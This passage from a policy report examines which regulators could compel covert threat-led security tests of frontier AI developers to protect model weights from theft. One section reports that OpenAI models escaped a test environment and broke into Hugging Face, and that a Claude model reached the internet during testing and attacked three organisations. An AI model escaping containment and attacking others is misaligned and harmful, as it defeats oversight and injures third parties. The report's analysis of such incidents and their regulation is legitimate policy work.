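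If the NSA ran a threat-led test, it would decide what a foreign state could do, imitate that state and then judge whether the company had done well enough. If it overestimated the attacker, the company might spend hundreds of millions of dollars defending against a threat that did not exist.

Some secrecy is unavoidable, because publishing exactly how a foreign service works would tell that service what the NSA had seen. The nuclear regulator also keeps the details of its attackers secret. A company can check the outcome of a test more easily than its score on a secret benchmark, since it should be able to tell from its own records whether the testers reached the weights. It can't judge as easily whether the attack was realistic, so somebody outside the NSA needs access to the intelligence and the authority to reject the plan. A test manager from another body could do this, and the company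 could appeal to a judge able to hear secret evidence.

An intelligence-linked agency might also keep the lessons from its tests secret. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cited reports that CAISI had received orders to stop publishing its findings from tests of frontier models. If an authority likewise withheld its findings on developers' security, one company could keep making a mistake that testers had already found at another. The law could require a secret report for developers and legislators and a shorter public one, as Congress does for nuclear plants.

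### Spies on the company's network

An NSA team that broke into a developer could come across users' conversations, including those of foreign officials whose communications the agency is supposed to collect. The company would have to trust the team not to pass them on. NSPM-11 forbids unlawful surveillance with AI, but it states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government. A law would need to forbid the testers from keeping or sharing anything they find unless it is evidence for the test or, as a narrow exception, a sign of a real intruder or a threat to life.

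The design of the test can reduce the temptation. The control team can place a harmless marked file beside the model weights, and testers who copy it show that they could have taken the weights. A made-up customer account can serve the same purpose for customer data. The company should keep its own record of everything the testers do, and the testers should remove their tools afterwards and prove that they have done so. An independent inspector could check the records, although outsiders would still have to take the inspector's word that nothing had leaked to the agency's intelligence staff.

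The NSA's offensive work creates a different conflict. If its testers found an unknown flaw in software that many companies use, reporting it would protect the developer and everyone else, while keeping it secret would let the NSA use it against foreign targets. The US government makes such choices through an interagency procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which does not always favor disclosure. The NSA kept a Windows flaw for its own use for years, until somebody stole EternalBlue, the tool that exploited it. In 2017 the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to disrupt hospitals in Britain and computers around the world.

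The conflict could also make the test less realistic. If the NSA used one of its best secret tools against a developer, the defenders might discover it, and the agency would no longer be able to rely on it. If the NSA held those tools back, the developer might pass the test even though a foreign state with similar tools would get through its defences.

The encryption episode suggests that the NSA sometimes puts defence first. Although breaking codes is part of its job, it responded to the labs' discoveries by warning the public sooner than even the companies had expected. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that on 2 December the agency told operators of national security systems to adopt quantum-resistant encryption immediately. But this is a single case, and the public would not hear about cases in which the agency kept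 quiet. A law should require the testers to report every flaw they find to the developer and to the software's maker. CISA could check that they did, since it has no use for the flaws.

Foreign customers may object even if the testers behave carefully. In 2014, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about NSA surveillance, the German government decided to end a contract with the American telecoms company Verizon, partly over concern about the company's relations with US intelligence. A European bank might similarly worry about an AI developer whose systems the NSA had broken into with official permission. The developer could not reassure the bank beforehand without revealing the test.

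These customers also have an interest in stopping hostile states from taking over the model they use. They object to the NSA running the test itself. The agency could instead write a "tearline", a declassified version of its intelligence that leaves out the sources, and approved commercial testers could plan the attack from it. The test would leave out some secret techniques, but the NSA would never enter the company's network. A civilian authority could then certify the test without giving foreign customers the findings.

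For most tests, this arrangement is probably better than using government teams. Government teams would be worth the extra difficulty for testing whether a developer can resist an operation by a top state attacker, especially if the developer works on classified contracts and its customers already accept a closer relationship with the NSA.

### What a statute would have to change

Congress already lets CISA search federal networks without permission, and could give it a similar power over AI developers above a chosen threshold. CISA also enforced security rules on private companies under a programme for high-risk chemical plants, but that authority ended in July 2023 when Congress failed to renew the law. Any new power over AI developers should not depend on frequent renewal, or companies might delay expensive repairs in the hope that it would lapse.

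Giving the NSA or the NCSC enforcement powers would be harder to justify, because it could make companies less candid, as it could with the AI security institutes. To keep companies' trust, the NCSC agreed with Britain's data protection regulator in 2023 not to pass on information from a company suffering an incident without that company's consent. The agencies could still contribute a great deal if another body chose the companies to test and ordered the repairs.

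| Present position | Change needed |
|---|---|
| CISA helps private companies on request (6 U.S.C. 659) | Let it test developers above a threshold without a request, on the order of the testing authority |
| The NSA's protective role centres on national security systems | Authorise it to supply intelligence and, where necessary, testers for developers' networks |
| NSPM-11 relies on willing companies | Create a duty to be tested and to repair serious weaknesses |
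| The NSA decides which models are covered, using a secret benchmark | Set a public threshold for which companies to test, with an appeal against inclusion |
| No law specifically limits what testers may do with information from a developer | Ban its use for intelligence collection and require the disclosure of flaws |
| The NCSC may advise and assist (Intelligence Services Act 1994, section 3) | Require it to share relevant assessments with the testing authority and keep its advisory role |

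Britain would need less new law for the NCSC than for the body that ordered the tests, because the 1994 Act already lets the NCSC help any organisation it thinks appropriate. The United States would also have to settle how the NSA and CISA divide the work. NSPM-11 directs agencies to coordinate their dealings with companies only "when practicable", which is too weak for covert test attacks because two teams that did not know about each other could mistake one another for a foreign intruder.

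The law should also reserve money for the testers. CISA's experience in 2025 shows how quickly an agency can lose people when a contract is cancelled. If the testing agency had no testers left, a developer due for a test every three years would know that no one could carry it out.

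## Regulators created by AI laws: the European AI Office and US states

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces a law that requires frontier developers to protect their models from theft. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and access to models, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. But these powers almost certainly do not include covertly attacking a developer's systems. California and New York require less. Developers must describe their own security and report some serious incidents, but neither state can order a security test under its AI law.

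### The duty to protect a model

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations, a tenth of the threshold for the top tier in RAND's plan. Article 55, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires the provider to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

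*Recital 115* lists model theft, unauthorised access and accidental leaks among the dangers. It suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets, which are much the same things that threat-led testers would attack.

The Act does not define "adequate", and unlike the US nuclear rules, it does not specify which attackers a company must be able to stop. The AI Office might think that a developer should withstand most state hackers, while the developer thinks that withstanding criminals is enough, and a court would have to decide between them. Article 55 also does not require any security test, whereas DORA requires large banks to undergo one every three years.

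The caseload would be manageable. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety and security code for these models assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have the strictest duties. Testing each provider every three years would mean about two to five tests a year. The experts also warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years. The Commission would then have to raise the threshold or choose companies in another way.

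### What the Commission can demand

*Article 91* allows the European Commission to request the documents a provider has drawn up to show compliance, and any additional information the Commission needs to check compliance, even without an incident or a suspicion. The Commission could therefore ask a developer for the reports of its past penetration tests, and a developer that gave misleading answers would risk a fine.

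*Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model if that information is not enough, or if the Office wants to investigate a "systemic risk" to the EU. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which consists of representatives of the member states, and can then request access to the model. Before August, developers could decline. The Next Web reported that Anthropic agreed in June to share its Mythos model, after months of requests from the EU.

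*Article 93*, on the power to request measures, lets the Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU, but not with Article 55, which contains the cybersecurity duty. To get a weakness fixed, the Commission would have to rely on another clause, which allows it to request "mitigation measures" after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. It can also restrict or recall a model, but taking a model off the market does not protect the weights on the company's servers.

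The Commission can fine a company that ignores a request under Article 93. *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to any developer with turnover below €500 million, so one with turnover of €20 million could be fined up to €15 million rather than €600,000. The Commission can also fine a company directly for breaching Article 55, so it can punish poor security even where it cannot easily dictate how to fix it.

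The European Commission can act sooner in an emergency. Its procedural rules, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), allow interim measures if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement. These measures can include keeping a model off the market but aren't limited to that, so the Commission might try to order a company to move its model weights off a vulnerable system.

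### Why an evaluation is not an attack

Under the procedural rules, the Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also require the company to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation.

A lawyer for the Commission could use these clauses to argue for threat-led tests. An evaluation may check whether a provider is meeting its obligations, and one obligation is to keep the model secure. Documents show only what the defences are supposed to do, so the AI Office needs to attack the defences to find out whether they work.

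The wording of the EU AI Act makes it hard to argue that Article 92 authorises threat-led testing. The article covers evaluations of "the general-purpose AI model concerned" and lets the Commission request access to that model. The company receives a written request with the reasons and a deadline, then gives the evaluators access. Threat-led testers have to find their own way in. They might deceive an employee or go through a supplier, and nothing in Article 92 permits either. By contrast, the UK's Communications Act expressly allows Ofcom to order tests that might damage a network.

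The clause on logging protects the confidentiality of the evaluators' work, for example by stopping a developer from learning which questions they put to the model, but it doesn't authorise them to hide in the developer's network. The Commission wrote the procedural rules under a power to set "detailed arrangements" for evaluations, so the rules could not create a kind of test that the Act had not allowed.

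EU courts would probably require clearer wording to authorise a covert break-in, which is a more serious intervention than most. In 1989, in a case brought by the chemical company Hoechst, the Court of Justice held that public authorities need a legal basis for any intervention in the private activities of a person or company.

The AI Office could still learn something useful with its existing powers. It could appoint a security expert and request the access an ordinary researcher has. The expert could then look for a way past the controls to the weights, as threat-led testers do after a leg-up. A developer might object that this evaluated its network rather than its model, but the rules mention hosting infrastructure, and the purpose would be to check compliance with Article 55. The exercise would test the inner defences but would not show whether an outsider could get in.

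A developer could also agree to threat-led testing as a binding commitment. Before the AI Office requests measures, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding under Article 93(3) and fine the provider for breaking them. A developer under investigation could offer to take a test every three years. The offer would have to count as a mitigation measure, which is plausible because the EU's code of practice lists attack exercises among its security mitigations. This is probably the closest the current Act comes to a compulsory test. It still depends on the developer making the offer, though the prospect of a large fine would give it a reason to.

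### Inspections and outside experts

Neither Articles 91 to 93 nor the procedural rules let officials enter a developer's premises. EU lawmakers expressly included such a power in the Digital Services Act, which lets the Commission inspect the offices of large online platforms.

The AI Office has broader powers over AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, when the same company makes the product and the model inside it. As first adopted, Article 75 of the AI Act gave the Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over these systems, which under EU product law include unannounced inspections. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* records that lawmakers strengthened the Office's enforcement powers in July 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. A right to inspect might get officials into a building where a developer runs its chatbot, but they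 would arrive openly, and the guards and administrators would know who they were.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation, choosing them through an open call, from a standing list, by public tender or directly from its Scientific Panel. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the panel has 60 members with experience in areas such as frontier AI, engineering and technical auditing. These selection routes don't guarantee that an expert has experience simulating attacks on a company, whereas the EU's rules for testing banks set minimum years of experience for outside testers.

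The rules on independence would suit threat-led testing better. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares ownership, management or staff with a developer, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to the choice. Checking contracts is sensible in such a small field, although a recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert.

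Staffing would be a bigger problem. Pisonero Hernández reported for *Agence Europe* that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The experts who led the drafting of the code had recommended 100 people for the safety unit and 200 for enforcing the Act as a whole. The Office already gets help from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but it would still need test managers who could challenge a plan to imitate a foreign intelligence service. It has no intelligence service of its own to consult, and member states, which keep responsibility for national security under the EU treaties, could refuse to share what they know.

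### What the Code of Practice asks for

Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice as one way to show that they comply with the Act. Under its *Safety & Security Chapter*, each company defines a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must cover insiders, non-state attackers, and "other expected threat actors". Because this list does not name foreign governments, a company could dispute whether it had to plan for them.

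An appendix on security assurance asks signatories for:

- regular independent security reviews, if their own expertise is inadequate
- frequent red-teaming to check network and physical access and to find gaps
- rewards for members of the public who report flaws
- periodic integrity tests of staff.

These measures could include a threat-led test, but a signatory can satisfy the Code without one. The signatory decides whether its own experts are good enough that it doesn't need an outside review. "Red-teaming" might mean an eight-month covert operation or a week of testing by colleagues, announced in advance. The Code calls for both the reviews and the red-teaming only "as appropriate". Signatories can also replace most of the listed measures with others that achieve the same objective.

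The AI Office receives some of the results. Before releasing a model, signatories must send it a report that describes their Security Goal and defences, explains how the defences meet the goal, and includes any available reports from outside security reviewers. They may redact the report only where national security law requires it. The Code does not require them to submit the findings of red-teaming by their own staff. They may also withhold an outside reviewer's report if a confidentiality agreement covers it, so a company could keep an embarrassing review from the Office by including a confidentiality clause in the reviewer's contract. The Commission could request the review under Article 91 if it knew the review existed.

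The first list of signatories to the Code, which the Commission published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that refuses is still bound by Article 55 and must show the AI Office by other means that its security is adequate. The EU could introduce threat-led tests without new legislation by revising the Code to ask for them. The signatories would probably want a say in the details, and any of them could leave.

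### The first inquiries and the research exemption

The AI Office first used its new powers in response to security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. By 31 July the Commission was in talks with both companies, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

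Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Euronews reporting, says that the AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. These requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

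On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The companies may have a good defence, because Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that this puts the incidents outside the Office's reach. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also questions whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Commission's likely answer, according to Stanciuc, who relays Bloomberg's sources, is that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exclusion also does not cover "testing in real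 world conditions", and an agent that attacks a real company is plainly operating in the real world, even though the developer did not intend it to.

This argument matters to threat-led testing because a spy would most want the models that a developer has not yet released. If the exclusion covers them, Article 55 might not require the developer to protect them. Recital 115 suggests that the duty does apply, since it mentions protection "along the entire model lifecycle", but a recital cannot override an article. Signatories of the Code have promised to protect unreleased weights, but that promise applies only while they remain signatories.

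In practice, a developer would find it hard to keep released and unreleased models separate. If the same administrators and internal networks can reach both sets of weights, a vulnerability in the research network also endangers the released models, which Article 55 clearly covers. The exclusion would matter most for a separate computing cluster that held only unreleased models. A law on threat-led testing should close this gap by imposing the duty on any company that possesses valuable weights, whether or not it has released them.

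### What the AI Office would need

The Office could not run threat-led tests without an amendment to the Act. DORA already contains most of the clauses that amendment would need.

| Task | What the EU can do now | Missing clause |
|---|---|---|
| Select and compel | Require access to a model, with fines for refusal | A duty on developers to take a covert test at fixed intervals |
| Approve scope | Specify the access it wants, including hosting infrastructure | Authority to include staff, offices, suppliers and research networks |
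| Supply or check threat intelligence | See which attackers a Code signatory plans for | A right to relevant national intelligence, and power to reject an attack plan |
| Set tester standards | Appoint experts and check their independence | Required experience in attacking live systems |
| Oversee in secret | Have logging of an evaluator's access switched off | A control team, and a ban on warning anyone else |
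| Receive full results | Request documents and information to check compliance | A duty to report every significant finding |
| Compel repair | Request mitigation after a worrying evaluation, restrict a model, impose fines | Power to order a repair because of a test finding |
| Certify and share lessons | Draw on the reports that companies submit | An attestation, and a safe way to pass lessons to other developers |

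The amendment would also have to change the procedure. If the Office had to consult the AI Board before every test, officials from 27 countries would know in advance which company was going to be tested. It would be safer for the Board to approve a yearly programme that leaves out company names and test dates.

The AI Office also evaluates models, so developers might speak less freely to it, as they might to an AI security institute with enforcement powers. But the Commission can already fine developers, so giving the Office threat-led testing would discourage openness less than giving it to AISI or CAISI would.

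### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main security rule requires "large frontier developers" to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. These are developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

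The state sets no minimum level of security for the framework, but it requires the company to follow the framework it publishes. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that promised a yearly attack by an outside team would therefore have to arrange one. The penalty also gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible and to use vague terms that are hard to violate.

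In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe California's approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. They accept that the state still needs to get better at assessing those claims. A threat-led test would be an obvious way to do this for claims about security.

Developers send incident reports to the California Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The theft of model weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer would not have to report that a foreign spy had copied its weights if nobody had yet been harmed. The draft federal law released in June 2026 would clearly improve on this by dropping the requirement of actual harm, a change noted in *Frontier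 AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of state and federal proposals.

New York's RAISE Act has much the same structure. Developers must publish a framework that covers the security of their weights and report incidents within 72 hours. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As amended, the law imposes its duties from 1 January 2027 and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services (DFS) to receive the reports.

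DFS is a promising place for the office because it already enforces cybersecurity rules on banks and insurers. These rules require a penetration test from both outside and inside the firm's network at least once a year. The firm arranges the test and may use its own qualified staff. DFS does not approve the scope, check the threat intelligence or monitor the simulated attack, so it has less experience of threat-led testing than the Bank of England. But its examiners know how to read test reports and pursue firms that ignore the findings.

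It cannot simply apply the banking rules to AI developers. Those rules cover firms that need a licence or similar authorisation under New York's banking, insurance or financial services laws. The RAISE Act is part of the state's general business law, so filing a report with the new office does not make a developer subject to the banking rules.

DFS might instead try to use its rulemaking power under the RAISE Act to require testing, but this would be legally risky. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down restrictions on indoor smoking because a state health council had made policy that the legislature had left unsettled. Developers could make the same argument against a rule that turned a duty to describe their security into a duty to undergo a test attack. A more modest rule, requiring each company to state when outsiders last tested its defences and what kind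 of test they ran, would be more likely to survive a challenge.

Illinois's SB 315 would go a little further, requiring independent audits of large developers and incident reports within 72 hours. The bill was awaiting the governor's signature when the Future of Privacy Forum compared it with the other laws. Ziosi and colleagues later counted Illinois among the states whose frameworks SB 53 had inspired. An auditor might check that a company had carried out the red-teaming it promised, but the Forum's comparison mentions no power to order a simulated attack.

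### What the states could and could not do

Neither California nor New York can select a developer for a threat-led test, approve its scope, check the intelligence behind it, set standards for the testers or oversee the attack. Neither state office has a foreign intelligence service, and a federal agency could refuse to share classified material with it. For test results, the states depend on published frameworks, incident reports and whatever the Attorney General can obtain in an investigation. They can penalise a developer for breaking a commitment, but they cannot order it to fix a weakness because testers found one. California's emergency office will publish anonymised summaries of the incident reports it receives, which is a first step towards sharing lessons.

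A state that wanted to become a testing authority would have to legislate for almost the whole process. Its law would need to require developers to undergo testing, set secrecy rules and standards for testers, let the authority see the full findings and order repairs, and exempt the findings from public records laws. Penalties of $1 million to $3 million would be too small, since a repair that delayed a developer's research could cost hundreds of times as much. California would have the practical advantage that its courts could enforce an order against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which all have their headquarters there, without any dispute about foreign jurisdiction.

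California has already acted after an incident. On 16 November 2026, it sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. A lawsuit can uncover documents that the company never meant to publish, and it can lead to repairs, because states often ask for them in a settlement. After hackers stole customers' card data from the retailer Target, the company agreed in a 2017 settlement with 47 states, including California, to hire an independent expert to assess its security.

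A settlement with OpenAI could similarly include regular threat-led tests, but it would bind only OpenAI, and only for the agreed period. Such a case also comes after the damage. That is tolerable when the victim can detect the attack and repair the damage, but a court cannot make a foreign government return stolen model weights.

### How federal preemption could close the state route

Congress can override, or "preempt", state laws. The draft Great American AI Act would bar states for three years from making or enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of an AI model. It would not affect generally applicable laws or laws about what happens after deployment, such as how a company offers a chatbot to the public.

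The Future of Privacy Forum expects the clause to affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 most. A state law on threat-led testing would be at least as vulnerable to it. The testers would attack the systems a company uses to train its models, and the law would apply only to companies that train such models, so a judge could easily conclude that the law regulated development.

A state could try to write a law that avoids the clause. It might require threat-led tests of every large company that holds dangerous or highly sensitive data, including chemical firms, hospitals and AI developers. A law that broad could count as one of general application, but it would attract many more opponents and require far more testers. The state might instead make the test a condition of offering a model to the public. That would fit the exception for deployment better, but a company could argue that the state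 had no right to test the servers that held its unreleased models.

California's suit might survive, depending on which laws it relies on, because a general duty not to endanger the public does not single out AI. DFS's rules for banks would also survive. The states could then still act after an incident, but they would lose most of their power to prevent one.

The draft would replace the state rules with independent audits and federal incident reports, but it would not give any federal body a clear power to order a covert attack. If Congress passed it as written, the United States could go three years without an authority that could require a threat-led test of a developer under an AI law.

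Its prospects are uncertain. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a much broader ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. But in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but a state planning to spend years building a testing programme would have to consider that the federal government, as well as the developers, might sue.

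## Existing regulators that could reach AI developers

Some regulators could reach a frontier developer through laws written for other purposes. Financial supervisors in the UK, EU and US oversee the technology suppliers that banks depend on. Infrastructure regulators in Europe have powers over data centres and cloud services, and a British bill would widen those powers in the UK. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can require a company to undergo regular outside security assessments for 20 years.

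None of these bodies clearly has the power today to order a threat-led test aimed at a developer's model weights. The UK financial regulators come closest, because they already run CBEST and have wide powers over suppliers that the Treasury designates. But those powers are meant to protect the services that banks buy, and a thief can copy weights without interrupting any service.

### British supervision of banks' suppliers

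Under section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the UK Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if a failure or disruption in its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it (HM Treasury, 2024). The Treasury must consider how much essential financial activities depend on those services, and how many and what kinds of firms use them. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA then oversee the supplier jointly.

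*Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) lists the nine suppliers the Treasury had designated by late November 2026. The first four, in July, were the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 followed in November. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among them. Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop AI models, but the Treasury designated the subsidiaries that sell their cloud services, and the oversight covers only specific systemic services.

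The Treasury could designate an AI developer as a critical third party. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) describes a rolling programme of designations, and the Act sets no maximum number, although the government expects to keep the list short. The November group includes two American entities, BlackRock Financial Management, Inc. and Bloomberg L.P., so a developer could be designated even if it had no British subsidiary. MPs on the Treasury Committee urged the government to designate AI providers as well as cloud companies in a January 2026 report on AI in finance, which Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* connects with the July designations.

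A designated supplier must run resilience tests, assess itself regularly and report major incidents, according to Tech Monitor. The supplier does most of this itself, but section 312N of the Act also lets a regulator direct it to do something or to stop doing something. Like the section 55M power over banks, this power does not depend on a breach. The Bank of England could plausibly use it to make a supplier take a test like CBEST on the systems behind a designated service. The regulators can also demand documents and commission reports from outside experts, as they can with banks.

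The sanctions are poorly suited to AI developers. The regulators can publicly censure a supplier, or restrict or ban its services to financial firms, but the Act does not let them impose fines. A ban on Amazon's cloud would hurt the banks that the regulators are trying to protect. A ban on an AI developer might harm banks less, but, like the loss of federal contracts, it might cost the developer less than an expensive repair.

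### The EU's overseers and banks' contracts

The EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets jointly designate critical suppliers under DORA. They named 19 in November 2025 and can supervise them directly, as Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025) reported. The list includes the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM and Orange, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The authorities must update the list every year, and neither developer is known to have joined it by early December 2026.

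One of the three authorities becomes the "lead overseer" of each supplier. It can demand information, investigate and inspect premises, usually after giving notice. If the supplier refuses to cooperate, the lead overseer can charge it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. A company with annual revenue of $36.5 billion averages $100 million a day, so it could be charged up to $1 million a day, or about $180 million over the full six months.

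That penalty can force a supplier to provide access and information, but not to make repairs. After an inspection, the lead overseer can only recommend changes. If the supplier ignores the recommendations, the overseer can say so publicly, and national supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks suspend or stop using the service.

DORA is also weaker outside Europe, where the lead overseer can inspect premises only if the supplier consents and the local authorities do not object. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give a British institute early access to new models, so it might well object to European inspectors in their data centres. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported similar doubts about how much control the authorities would have over American cloud companies. In January, Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators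 Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026) reported that British and European regulators had agreed to coordinate their oversight. The agreement should help them avoid duplicating work, but it gives neither side any power in California.

DORA can also reach suppliers that have not been designated. Under Article 30, when a bank buys technology for a critical or important function, the contract must require the supplier to take part in the bank's threat-led tests. If a test might disturb the supplier's other customers, Article 26 allows a "pooled" test, in which the supplier hires the outside testers and several banks take part. An AI developer that sold a model to a large European bank for approving payments, for example, could therefore be included in a compulsory test overseen by a financial authority.

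This is probably the quickest of the financial routes, because the duty is already in force and the authorities know how to run the tests. But it wouldn't reach a developer whose AI banks used only to draft emails and summarise meetings, and a developer could avoid it by refusing to sell to banks for critical functions. Even if the developer were covered, the authority would be testing the bank's service, not the developer as a whole.

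### Bank suppliers in the United States

The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets a bank's federal supervisor regulate and examine covered services that the bank pays another company to perform, as if the bank were performing them on its own premises. The supervisor is the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation or the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, depending on the bank. The Act does not require a list of critical suppliers.

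The Act covers clerical, bookkeeping, accounting and statistical work and "similar functions". That probably includes a model that checks transactions for fraud, but might not include one that helps the bank's programmers write code. Regulators have applied the Act to large technology companies. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that Federal Reserve examiners had visited an Amazon data centre in Virginia. Regulators do not publish a list of the suppliers they examine, and as of late 2026 no AI developer was publicly known to have been examined.

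American supervisors can examine a supplier's work "as if the bank were doing it", but they do not require banks to take covert attack tests, so they have no such requirement to extend to suppliers. They could inspect a developer's records, interview its engineers and press it to fix any problems they found. Their formal powers over a supplier are narrower than those over a bank, so much of the pressure would come from telling the developer's bank customers about those problems.

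Examiners may also be less willing to press firms than they were. In October, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to drop new policies that make it harder to criticise banks formally, because she feared the policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). Examiners who hesitate to criticise a bank will probably hesitate even more to criticise its supplier.

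### Theft that interrupts no service

All three financial laws concern services to banks. If a bank uses a developer's model to spot fraudulent payments, an intruder who shut the model down would leave the bank without fraud checks, and one who secretly altered it could make it approve a criminal's transfers. Financial supervisors could justify testing the developer against both attacks. But an intruder who only copied the weights would leave the model working as before, and the bank might never notice.

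A test of defences against tampering would also give the supervisors some evidence about theft. The computers that run the model must hold a copy of its weights, and someone who can alter that copy can often read it too. The testers might therefore show that they could have taken the weights, even if the agreed target was the fraud service. But they would have no reason to attack the separate research systems where the developer keeps its unreleased models.

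Section 312L is a weak legal basis for acting on model theft, because it concerns the failure or disruption of a supplier's services, and those continue after a theft. A supervisor could reasonably argue on economic grounds that theft still threatens financial stability, because criminals or a hostile state might use the stolen model to attack banks. But the same reasoning would let financial regulators supervise anyone who held a dangerous tool, including software firms that had never dealt with a bank.

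### The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The UK's Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 impose security duties on companies that provide essential services, such as energy, water and transport. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend them, but it was not yet law in early December 2026. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to look at the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

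As introduced, the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would make data centres an essential service. It covers those with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the data centre only for its own use. A large AI computing cluster in Britain would easily exceed both thresholds. Ofcom would supervise the operators, and its experience with TBEST would be useful.

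The duty falls on whoever operates the data centre. If a developer rented space from a data centre company, Ofcom could check that company's locks, power supply and networks, but would have no direct authority over the developer's own software and staff. Most leading developers also train their models abroad. The government included data centres because of concerns about outages. A UK government factsheet describes a failure that cost a hospital trust £1.4 million in unplanned technology spending, and notes that 62% of large businesses rely on data centre services.

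Regulators could also designate "critical suppliers" to the companies they oversee. If an energy company came to depend on an AI model, the energy regulator might designate the model's developer. The difficulty, as with the financial laws, is that the regulator would have to show that an incident at the developer could disrupt an essential service.

Ministers would have a more direct option under Part 3 of the Bill, which would let the Secretary of State bring new sectors under the rules by regulation, as the minister explained in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)* (2026). The Secretary of State could try to add frontier AI development, and the regulations could name Ofcom or another body as its regulator. As introduced, the Bill allows this only for activities essential to the economy or to the daily functioning of society. Ministers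 could probably make that case for supplying widely used models, but they would find it harder for training an unreleased model in California.

Part 4 lets ministers give a company directions on national security grounds. A government amendment in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) describes these directions as being for "particular circumstances involving a risk to national security interests". Ministers might use one to have a developer tested after a warning that a foreign service was targeting it, but the wording suits a routine test every three years much less well.

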